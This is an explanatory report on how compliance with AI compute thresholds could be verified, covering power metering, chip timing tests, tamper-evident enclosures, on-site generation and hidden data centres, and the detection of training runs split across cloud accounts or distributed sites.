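The best defence is a second meter that the operator can't alter in the same way. If a rack holds 72 processors that each draw 700 watts but report half of that, their reports add up to about 25 kilowatts, while the rack meter shows more than 50. If the processors under-reported by only 5%, the gap would be 2.5 kilowatts, and to notice it the verifier would need to know quite precisely how much power the fans and network equipment use.

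*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the flexHEG report, also favours several independent sources of data, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them. It suggests collecting readings through the module that manages a server, which already has access to power data and can be replaced without changing the motherboard. But the module isn't on the main data path, so an operator may find it easier to feed it false readings.

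If an attestation key is stolen, its signatures can no longer be trusted. In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to the hardware recovered attestation keys from commercial confidential-computing platforms at low cost. According to Monfared and colleagues, Nvidia's documentation for the H100 states that its confidential-computing feature is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

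That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider not to take the servers apart, but in metering, the party with access to the servers is the one being checked. O'Gara and colleagues recommend generating the key inside the device so that the factory never has a copy that could leak. If an attack works on a whole generation of chips, the verifier can stop accepting their signatures, but it then also loses the reports from honest operators who use those chips.

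### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on trusted readings at all. They assume that the operator may control both the computer and the chip's firmware. The verifier sends the chip a task that includes fresh random numbers, so that nobody can prepare the answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the reply comes late. They tested four kinds of task:

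| Task | What it competes for |
|---|---|
| Trying many inputs until one gives a hash below a set target | Memory and general processing units |
| A long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | General processing units |
| Multiplying large matrices | Tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI |
| Computing a hash from a large block of random data that the chip must keep in its memory | Memory space |

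The search for a low hash depends on luck, so a single reply provides little information. The search time follows an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average, so averaging 100 replies still leaves an uncertainty of about 10%. The time taken by the chain of squarings is much more predictable.

On a T4, an older data-centre processor, a language model using 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the hash search more than one using 2 gigabytes. On an H100, larger models also delayed the matrix task more.

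The memory test gave the clearest result. Monfared and colleagues put 60 gigabytes of random data in the H100's memory and sent challenges at unpredictable times. If the data had moved to the computer's main memory, the chip had to fetch it over a slower link:

extra delay ≈ data fetched / speed of the link

Fetching 20 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes a second, for example, adds 0.4 seconds to a reply. In the experiment, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. Running a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the chip's memory and noticeably delayed the reply.

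The first three tasks raise power consumption and slow legitimate work while they run. The memory test has almost no effect on either, but it takes up most of the chip's memory, so it is better for checking chips that are supposed to be idle than chips that are supposed to be working.

The operator could also pass a task to another chip. Monfared and colleagues chose tasks that run slowly on other types of hardware, and they propose using small rounding differences to identify the chip model. They accept that an identical chip would still pass. Substituting a chip in the memory test would gain the operator little, because the substitute has to store the 60 gigabytes and so has little room for anything else. With the other tasks, one undeclared chip could complete them for several busy chips in turn, unless the verifier challenged all the chips at once.

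Monfared and colleagues didn't set alarm thresholds or measure how often the tests would be wrong. They describe the results as indications of use and don't claim that the method withstands every attack. The method could provide evidence against a false claim that a chip was idle, but it couldn't distinguish training from inference, because a late reply doesn't show what kind of work caused it.

### Enclosures

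Protecting the sensor and the key requires a physical barrier. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels that give a rough scale of protection:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case, with circuits that erase secrets if someone opens a cover |
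| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

In mid-2025, IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about their defences, so it is unclear how long the devices would withstand attacks by a state's laboratory.

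A certificate also covers only what is inside the boundary, so a level 4 case around the key does not protect a shunt outside it.

A sensing mesh, a layer of fine conductors around the device, can detect intrusion. Cutting or drilling through it changes its electrical properties, and a monitoring circuit then erases the key. The circuit must react within milliseconds and needs power at all times, even during shipping, so the device needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a system that sends radio waves around the inside of the case and detects changes in their reflections.

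A physically unclonable function (PUF) can protect a device that has no power. It derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. If those differences are in the mesh, damaging the mesh changes the measurements, and the device can no longer derive its key. But deriving a key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running device, so the mesh also needs active monitoring. The more common PUFs measure memory cells inside a chip and don't protect the case around it.

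A PUF is better suited to a meter than to a system that has to disable AI chips after tampering. To disable a chip, the designer could use the PUF's key to encrypt something the chip needs, such as its firmware, but a single leaked unencrypted copy could bring every disabled chip back into use. A meter only has to lose its ability to sign, and leaked firmware doesn't restore its key.

AI processors are much harder to enclose than the small security modules engineers developed these techniques for. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and nearly all of it becomes heat that has to leave through the enclosure. The mesh must somehow cover the openings for air or coolant. Fast connections to other chips also need openings, and each connector is a possible place to attach a probe. Encryption can protect the data outside the enclosure, but it can slow communication between the chips.

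A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would keep the fastest connections inside. But technicians would have to open it whenever a part failed, and the verifier would have to supervise the repair and reseal the rack. When O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody had extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips. They suggested starting with reprogrammable chips if the makers of AI processors wouldn't cooperate.

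An outside meter avoids most of these difficulties because it uses little power and sends little data. Its electronics could probably go into the kind of case that already protects cryptographic keys. The coil and the supply cable would remain outside the case, so the verifier would still need to seal and inspect them.

### Preventing tampering or detecting it

A tamper-evident seal is simpler than an enclosure that erases keys, since it needs no battery and can't destroy anything by mistake. But a skilled attacker may be able to open and close it without leaving a trace. Technical Options notes that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but that defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would probably be difficult.

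Whether detecting tampering is enough depends on the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues use a classification by Aarne and colleagues, which ranges from attackers who spend little and are very averse to discovery to attackers who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. In between are attackers who spend heavily but want to stay hidden. Seals can deter anyone who fears discovery, but a state that has decided to leave a treaty can break them, and they are then useful only as a warning to the other side.

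Random sampling works for devices as it does for network records. If an operator has altered 100 of 10,000 devices (1%), a random 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of about 95%. But the inspector also has to recognise it. If p is the share of altered devices, q the chance of recognising one and n the number inspected, the chance of a discovery is roughly:

1 − (1 − p × q)^n

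If q is 50%, 300 inspections have a 78% chance of success, and the inspector needs about 600 to raise that to 95%. If q is 10%, 300 inspections have only a 26% chance. q could be close to zero for the kind of sabotage during manufacture that Cankaya describes, and a larger sample would then hardly help.

If the operator alters only ten of the 10,000 devices, 300 inspections have a 26% chance of including one. But ten chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second each could perform at most 8.6×10^22 operations in 100 days, which is below every threshold in the laws described earlier. To hide 10^25 operations in that time, the operator would have to falsify the readings of at least 1,157 chips. A random sample of 25 would then have a 95% chance of including one. Inspectors should therefore base the sample size on the amount of computing they need to rule out.

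The inspector has to choose which devices to examine on arrival, or the operator could replace any altered ones beforehand. Thorough examination may mean taking devices apart. Dismantling 300 processors worth $30,000 each would cost $9 million per inspection, while dismantling separate meters would cost far less.

### Faults that look like cheating

Seals crack in transit, sensors wear out and network failures interrupt reports. If one seal in 200 breaks by accident, an inspector who checks 300 devices at an honest site will find 1.5 broken seals on average. At a site where the operator has also broken the seals on 1% of the devices, the average is about 4.5. If the verifier treats three or more broken seals as suspicious, it would flag about 83% of these cheating sites, but also 19% of honest ones.

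Enclosures that erase keys when they detect tampering can make false alarms expensive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure had one false alarm every 100 years, the 29,000 chips in the earlier example would have 290 a year, or about one every 30 hours. If each false alarm permanently disabled a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose $8.7 million a year. Erasing only the signing key would be much cheaper, but somebody would still have to inspect the device and give it a new key.

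The readings can help distinguish accidents from cheating. A seal that broke by accident shouldn't affect the meter, so its readings should still agree with those from the rack. A faulty sensor may read too high or too low, whereas an operator who wants to hide work benefits only from low readings. A site where nearly all the faulty sensors read low would deserve a closer look, unless that type of sensor normally fails that way.

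The verifier could treat a device with a broken seal like a chip that doesn't report, and assume that it ran at full speed until it was replaced. The verifier would then not have to judge each fault. If 50 of the 10,000 chips were in this state for a full 100 days, the verifier would have to allow for up to 4.3×10^23 hidden operations. That is about 4% of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the verifier could tolerate this many faults without accusing anyone.

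## On-site generation and undeclared sites

An operator doesn't have to tamper with a meter if the electricity never passes through it. A utility meter records only what crosses the connection between the grid and the site, while the site's actual use is:

site consumption = grid supply + on-site generation − exports to the grid

Batteries that smooth a data centre's load affect when it draws energy from the grid, but they barely change the total drawn over a few weeks. Behind-the-meter generation, electricity made on the user's side of the utility meter, can alter that total completely. A data centre that made all its own power could train a model around the clock without buying any electricity.

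The difficulty of detection depends on what the operator has declared. The operator may openly run a power plant beside a declared data centre, conceal a second power supply at one, or keep the whole site secret. If the site is secret, the verifier has nowhere to put a meter.

### Power plants beside data centres

Developers build most on-site generation to avoid waiting for a grid connection, not to hide data centres. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that about 2 gigawatts of on-site gas generation was running at data centres worldwide in March 2026, according to BloombergNEF, its energy research arm. Companies planned another 114 gigawatts in 115 projects, almost 90% of them in the United States, and had about 7.5 gigawatts under construction. 451 Research, as reported by S&P Global, counted six working data centres that drew about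 1 gigawatt from on-site gas.

Many of these planned plants may never be built. *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) reports that the energy-data firm Enverus expects on-site plants to supply 22.5 gigawatts of demand from new US data centres between 2026 and 2030. That is only about a fifth of the US capacity in BloombergNEF's count, though part of the gap arises because some of the planned plants would open later and sites need spare generators in case some break down. The 22.5 gigawatts is still about 36% of all the data-centre capacity that Enverus expects the country to add.

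The equipment is mostly gas-fired and often improvised. E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* describes developers using truck-mounted generators and turbines originally designed for aircraft or cruise ships. Elon Musk's xAI is the best-known case. It brought in gas generators on trucks to power what was then the world's largest data centre, according to Cleanview, a firm that tracks such projects.

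That data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines there from the air. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running, which was the number in xAI's permit application. The group then published thermal images that it said showed heat from at least 33. It had found a mismatch between declared and actual generation without entering the site or seeing an electricity bill.

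A rule enforced through the grid connection, such as a pause on new connections, would not affect a site that powers itself. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), examines how well proposed AI treaties could be enforced as the forbidden computations get smaller. It says that hiding from power monitoring is relatively straightforward at any scale because operators can generate power off the grid, and that policies asking data centres to supply their own power may make off-grid generation normal.

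If the operator declares its generators, the verifier can account for them by measuring the electricity after all the supplies have joined. The 60 switchboard meters that would cover Meta's site would give the same readings whether the power came from the grid or from a gas engine. The verifier could also meter the generators and the grid connection, and check that their total matches what the switchboards deliver. Inspectors would still have to look for cables that bypass the meters.

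### An energy balance for a concealed supply

Suppose a declared site has 30,000 registered chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At full load they need 42 megawatts, but the utility records only 20. The operator says about 15,700 of the chips were switched off, which would explain the missing 22 megawatts.

If the chips were actually running on gas engines that turn 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity, and a cubic metre of gas contains 38 megajoules, the engines would need:

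fuel power = 22 MW / 0.38 ≈ 58 MW

gas per day = 58 MW × 86,400 seconds / 38 MJ per cubic metre ≈ 130,000 cubic metres

Over 100 days, 22 megawatts would power about 5.4×10^25 operations at the earlier rate of 3.5 picojoules each. That is more than five times the EU's threshold, so the gap is worth investigating.

If the gas comes through a pipeline, the gas company meters it, and the verifier can ask that company for its readings. If it comes as liquefied gas in road tankers that each carry the equivalent of 25,000 cubic metres, the site needs five or six deliveries a day. Most data centres also have enough backup generators to keep running through a power cut, and the operator might use those instead. At the same efficiency, they would burn nearly 140,000 litres of diesel a day, which is four to five tankers of 30,000 litres. The verifier could count either kind of delivery with a camera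 at the gate.

Some supplies wouldn't show up this way. An operator beside a gas field might take gas before it reaches anyone else's meter, and a small hydroelectric dam needs no fuel. Solar panels need none either, but they are hard to hide. If panels averaged 25% of their rated output, supplying 22 megawatts continuously would take about 88 megawatts of panels, covering more than a square kilometre, plus batteries for the night.

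Generator purchases can also help reveal undeclared sites. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* used permits and orders, rather than developers' press releases, to identify specific equipment deals at about two thirds of the projects it tracked. This was possible partly because a few manufacturers, such as Caterpillar, GE Vernova and Siemens, dominate the market. A treaty could require them to report large sales, but this would work less well for second-hand engines and truck-mounted generators. Cleanview also found no specific equipment deals at the remaining third of the projects, even though their developers had no treaty to evade.

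Burning fuel on the site also produces more heat. The 42 megawatts that the chips and their cooling use all become heat, and the engines lose another 36 megawatts through their exhaust and radiators. The site would give off about 78 megawatts of heat, almost four times as much as if the operator's account were true.

Counting the cooling units from outside wouldn't show whether the chips were running, because the site would have the units either way. Power estimates based on cooling equipment are also imprecise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, told 404 Media that actual cooling capacity can be twice or half what its model estimates (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). In this example, that error is about as large as the difference between 20 and 42 megawatts.

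An inspector inside the building could do much better by measuring the cooling water:

heat removed = mass of water per second × 4.2 kJ per kg per °C × temperature rise

If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing 42 megawatts of heat takes about 1,000 kilograms of water a second, and removing 20 megawatts takes about 480. The operator could put the hidden chips on a separate cooling loop, but that would add pipes that inspectors could find.

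The balance fails if the hidden supply feeds chips that aren't on the register. A site with 14,300 registered chips should draw about 20 megawatts, and the utility's reading would match that even if another 15,700 chips ran on a hidden gas supply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists three places to hide chips at a declared data centre: among the declared ones in a server room, in an area that supposedly contains none, or in a secret room. It proposes design checks like those at nuclear plants, searches for undeclared items, video surveillance and inspections of whatever leaves the site. In this case, fuel and heat are better evidence than the electricity bill because they don't depend on the register being complete.

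### What cryptocurrency miners did

Cryptocurrency miners, who run specialised chips day and night to earn digital coins, have already tested governments' ability to find computers that use a lot of power. After China banned mining in 2021, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that the country's share of the computing behind Bitcoin fell to zero in July and August but was back above 20% by September. The Centre thought it unlikely that so many machines had restarted within a month, and suspected that miners had kept working while disguising their location.

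CNBC interviewed one of these miners in December 2021. He had spread his machines over several sites so that no single site stood out on the grid, and he took some of his power from small local sources, such as dams, that weren't connected to the grid.

Cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia usually stole their electricity. The energy ministry said in 2025 that miners at nearly 14,000 premises had cost the national utility about $1.1 billion since 2020. Theft is easier for a utility to notice than private generation, because it leaves a gap between the electricity sent to a neighbourhood and the total on the customers' meters. The authorities have also searched with thermal drones and hand-held sensors. An off-grid operator leaves no such gap, so only the drones and sensors would find it.

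Internet traffic also makes miners easier to detect than AI developers. Most miners pool their work online and must stay in contact with the pool, and Cambridge based its estimates on the internet addresses they used. A training run sends very little data outside the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator could disconnect the training network altogether. But miners can spread out over many small sites more easily because their machines work independently, while the chips that train a large model normally need fast connections to one another.

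Lawful cryptocurrency mining also makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Energy Information Administration count of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and individual sites of up to 500 megawatts. Mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories all draw high, steady power, much as data centres do. A verifier with complete utility records would therefore find many customers with similar power use.

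### Looking for a site nobody declared

Baker and colleagues think satellite images could help find hidden data centres, but regard them as a less robust supplement to their six layers. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, and think states could use both visual and infrared satellites for this purpose within a year. Infrared images might reveal a working data centre because it stays at nearly the same temperature throughout the day. Neither kind of image is likely to show whether the computers inside run AI.

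Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A site that generated all its own power could do without a substation, but its generators would have to run all the time. Cooling is harder to avoid, and Koopmanschap and Barten base most of their analysis on it. They measure sites in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100) and allow about 1 kilowatt for each.

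A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Such cooling equipment is unusual for a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

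A program by Joshua Clymer that picks out data centres in satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit of 10,000 rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Knowing where to look is also harder than recognising a data centre in a picture. Epoch AI starts from news reports, permits and company documents, and told 404 Media that it can miss sites below 100 megawatts because nobody has written about them. A verifier who examines every building in a region may therefore be able to find sites as small as about 10 megawatts, while one who relies on public records may find only those above about 100 megawatts.

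All these figures assume that the operator isn't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. An operator could put the chips underground, or in a factory that already uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat. Vibration and noise sensors can help detect underground sites, but they have to be nearby, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but not for searching a country. An operator might also defeat them by damping the vibrations.

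Putting the chips underwater would be less practical. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 megawatts. Power cables can carry that much, and seawater would cool the chips. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per processor, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand.

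If a state accepted the delays or installed enough spare equipment, the finished underwater site would be hard to find. Thermal imaging would probably fail except in shallow, calm water. The best chance of detecting the site would come during construction, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and trackers can follow their transponders. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely.

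### Counting the missing chips

A verifier can also estimate how many chips are unaccounted for, which puts an upper bound on the size of a hidden site. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips in specific buildings, but traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unexplained.

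A million chips is a very loose limit, about 34 times the 29,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Smuggling makes the accounts less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total computing power. Indictments and news investigations cover only about 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

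A chip registry would work much better for future chips than for existing ones. If it tracked every new chip to a monitored building, no hidden site could grow after the treaty began, and the verifier would only have to search for chips made earlier. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests using customs data to track other important components too. Inspectors would at least know where to look if large shipments of transformers, chillers or network switches went to a place with no declared data centre.

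### How long a site would have to stay hidden

The limits above say how large a site might escape notice, but not for how long. The time it needs is easier to calculate. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4×10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier example:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
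| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | 8 years | 79 years |

A site with 100,000 chips could pass the higher threshold in a month, so the verifier would have to find it during construction. Epoch AI notes that data centres come into service in stages over months or years, which gives satellites time to record land clearing and roof construction. Satellites would record much less if an operator moved chips into an existing factory.

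Smaller sites are less visible but have to stay hidden for longer. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the verifier has a 5% chance each month of finding a 10,000-chip site and a 1% chance of finding a 1,000-chip one. By the same formula as for random inspections, the chance of finding a site before it reaches 10^26 operations is about 40% for the larger one and 60% for the smaller, because the smaller one has to run for 95 months. An operator could finish sooner by dividing the work among several small sites.

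The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates with 80% confidence that if China began a year before a treaty with the United States, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the US getting unambiguous evidence. Comments on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quote this estimate. One comment puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and another says the estimate doesn't account for the chance that the US might discover the project later.

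That many H100s would draw about 1.5 gigawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, though newer chips would need less for the same work. Generating that power from gas at 38% efficiency would take about 9 million cubic metres a day. An operator hiding that much computing in one place would need a large power station that drew no scrutiny, so it would more plausibly spread the chips over many sites.

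## Splitting work across accounts, meters and cloud providers

An operator that can't hide a site may still be able to hide the size of a job by splitting it across genuine, correctly metered accounts. A cloud account covers processor time from one provider, and an electricity account covers the energy metered under one supply contract. A company can open several accounts of either kind, in its own name or under other names.

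Any rule with a threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $18,000 to hide may deposit $9,000 at one branch on Monday and $9,000 at another on Wednesday. This is called structuring, the source of the term "compute structuring". Under American law, a bank must add together cash deposits made on the same day if it knows they come from the same person. Dividing a deposit to avoid the report is also a crime, even if the person earned the money honestly. A compute law could copy both rules, but intent would be harder to prove because developers often have innocent reasons to use several cloud providers, such as price or a shortage of chips.

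### One training run in five accounts

Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly more than California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It rents processors from five providers, opening two accounts in its own name and three through subsidiaries. It runs about 2×10^25 operations on each account, which takes about 5,800 chips for 100 days at the speed assumed in the earlier example.

| How the checker adds up the work | Largest total found | Result against 10^26 |
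|---|---|---|
| By account | 2×10^25 | Passes all five checks |
| By customer name | 4×10^25 | Passes |
| By common owner | Slightly more than 10^26 | Fails |

Splitting the run doesn't change the developer's legal duties, because California's threshold applies to the model, not the account. It only means that no single provider has evidence that the model is over the threshold.

Failing the common-owner check doesn't prove a violation either. A company with five unrelated models of 2×10^25 operations each would also fail, even though no single model reaches the threshold. If the developer bought one of the five accounts through a reseller, the total attributed to it would fall to 8×10^25 and it would pass, unless the reseller disclosed its customer.

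Providers could also report customers who are still well below the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers count the chip-hours each customer uses and set warnings at fractions of the legal limit. Each account in the example uses about 14 million chip-hours, a fifth of the whole run, so a warning at 10% would flag all five. To avoid the warning, the developer would need more than ten accounts.

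*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that evading a threshold would take more than ten providers, and that finding that many with enough capacity would be a formidable challenge. The number needed depends on how far the run exceeds the threshold. A run of 10^27 operations needs more than ten accounts to keep each below 10^26, but a run of just over 10^26 needs only two.

### Joining the records

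To add up the five accounts, someone needs:

- **Verified identity.** Each provider has to confirm who its customer is, and all of them need to use the same identifier, such as a company registration number.
- **Beneficial ownership.** The records must name the people or companies that ultimately control each customer, or the three subsidiaries will look like strangers.
- **Shared reporting.** Providers must report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expect each provider to notice when one customer poses as several, but suggest an information-sharing mechanism for customers who buy from different companies.
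- **Rules for confidential data.** A provider's customer list is commercially valuable, and a customer's usage may reveal its plans to competitors.

Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy to detect a run split across one provider's data centres, because the provider can see all of them. Detection is harder when the run is split between companies, and harder still when those companies are in different countries, because a regulator may have no power to demand a foreign provider's records.

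The central body could receive a coded customer identifier, the number of chip-hours and the dates, and ask for a name only if the total was too high. It wouldn't need to see any code or training data. Limiting the reports this way might also help them survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the government may require objective figures such as processing power and training time, but that demands for subjective assessments or invasive disclosure raise constitutional problems.

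### Detecting a divided run

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) base a detection procedure on this kind of joint record. They consider jobs that run one after another or in parallel, and training disguised as other work. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model, that these providers identify their customers and share reports, and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

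1. The provider compares each job with limits on its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and one above only some of them as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 at this stage, so that smaller pieces of a run still count.
2. The flagged jobs of each customer are combined across providers.
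3. Jobs that ran one after another are added together.
4. Jobs that ran in parallel are added together if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. If any of these totals, or a combination of them, exceeds the limit for operations or speed, an inspector investigates the customer.

The procedure would flag all five jobs in the example. It should also work if the developer used the accounts in turn, renting 29,000 chips from each provider for 20 days and then moving the partly trained model to the next one. Seferis and Fist consider this sequential use the simplest and cheapest form of structuring, because the training hardly changes. If the model and its training state took up 5 terabytes, each transfer would take a little over an hour at 10 gigabits per second.

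Seferis and Fist argue for their procedure but didn't test it on real jobs. They point out that someone disguising a training run can add activity but can't remove the operations that training needs. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs, and assume that inspecting the few companies able to train leading models wouldn't cost too much.

Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence depends entirely on each provider recognising training on its own machines. If customers can disguise training, the records contain nothing suspicious to add up, and in their tests the hardest disguise to detect went unnoticed more than half the time. The objection matters most for customers with a lot of permitted work. If a customer rents chips and serves no public product, a regulator could count everything it runs as possible training. That wouldn't work for a company with a popular chatbot,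 because the chatbot's inference alone may exceed 10^26 operations.

### What it costs to divide training

Running parts of a training job in parallel at different sites is harder than using the sites in turn. The sites normally have to exchange results after every step, as processors in one building do, and each exchange involves about as much data as the model itself:

time per exchange = parameters × bytes per parameter / link speed

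A model with 160 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 320 gigabytes. Sending that over a single 400-gigabit data-centre link takes about 6 seconds, and data centres use many such links at once. Over a 100-megabit internet connection it takes about seven hours, and a run may need many thousands of exchanges.

Low-communication training reduces both the number of exchanges and their size. In DiLoCo, the best-known family of methods, each site trains its own copy for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites can also compress those changes. Compressing them by a factor of 150 shrinks the exchange in the example to about 2 gigabytes, which takes less than three minutes on the same connection. If the sites also exchange only once every 19 steps, total traffic falls by a factor of about 2,850. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some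 of the computation.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. The run trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet with 4.8×10^23 operations, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. The processors spent 94.5% of the time computing, and the model matched the quality of Llama-2-70B, Meta's 2023 model. Seferis and Fist had doubted that these methods would scale, because the experiments they cited used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. That doubt now looks much weaker, but nobody has published a run near 10^25 operations.

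Rahman used a simulator to estimate what larger runs would require. He assumed that a treaty required registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, as Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The simulated developer therefore spreads its hardware over small sites, called nodes, each below that limit. The nodes communicate at 100 megabits per second, and the run lasts up to about two years.

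| Useful operations | Nodes | Share of the computation that is useful | Hardware cost | Operations that would produce an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | 37% | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 3.8×10^25 | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2×10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion | 2.1×10^25 |

The last column is lower than the first because a small node can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. In the bottom row, nodes work in groups that share a model too large for any one node.

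Rahman's own figures cast doubt on his conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The $3.8 billion run is only as good as a centralised run of 2.1×10^25 operations, the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Sacks's figure for today's leading models is almost 50 times that. Rahman argues that the adjustment is too harsh when a developer uses only moderately more data than optimal, but in this run the excess is 51-fold.

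Wasted operations also count toward a legal threshold. By the percentages in the table, the run with 3.8×10^25 useful operations performs about 2.5×10^26 in total, well above California's limit. Splitting a run therefore uses more electricity and chip-hours, which a verifier might notice, but it also spreads them over many places.

The simulator also extrapolates far beyond the experiments it is based on. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, but some simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 10^26.

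The five-account developer would have a much easier task than the one in the simulation, because it has only five sites and cloud data centres have faster connections. In the simulator, 16 nodes with links of 1 gigabit per second reach 10^25 useful operations and waste only 18% of the computation. Cloud customers who split a run into a few large parts might therefore waste only a modest share of their computation.

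### Whether the traffic reveals the run

Seferis and Fist expect data exchanges to reveal parallel runs, because the traffic recurs at regular intervals and is still large after a thousandfold reduction. Rahman thinks internet monitoring would be nearly useless. The nodes he describes use less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average American home's download speed of 310, and the operator can encrypt the traffic, vary its timing and route it through other servers.

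They are describing different observers. A cloud provider knows which machines are running a large job and where those machines send data, so it has a fair chance of noticing regular exchanges. An internet company sees only encrypted traffic from one customer among millions. Kryś and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, also suggest monitoring data volumes and internet addresses, but warn that this will be difficult unless cloud providers share information.

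Rahman prefers to monitor the hardware and the people. An operator can stay under a limit based only on computing speed by choosing older chips with a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory, so a node can hold a larger model. He proposes registering any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about 50% and require about five times as many nodes for a model of the same quality.

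More nodes also require more purchases, premises and technicians. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and chip registries as highly effective against private groups, but whistleblowing as weak against states. Audits of a company's spending could also help, since buying even $31 million of processors produces invoices.

### Work that divides freely

Inference doesn't need fast links between sites, because one customer's question doesn't depend on another's answer. A company can send half its requests to one provider and half to another with almost no loss of efficiency. The same is true of generating training data, in which a finished model writes millions of examples for training another model.

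Reinforcement learning can be partly split up. The model's attempts at each task can run on scattered machines that periodically receive a fresh copy of the model, while the updates take place in one cluster. A provider hosting only the attempts would see only inference, and connecting them to the training run would require checking whether the accounts involved share an owner.

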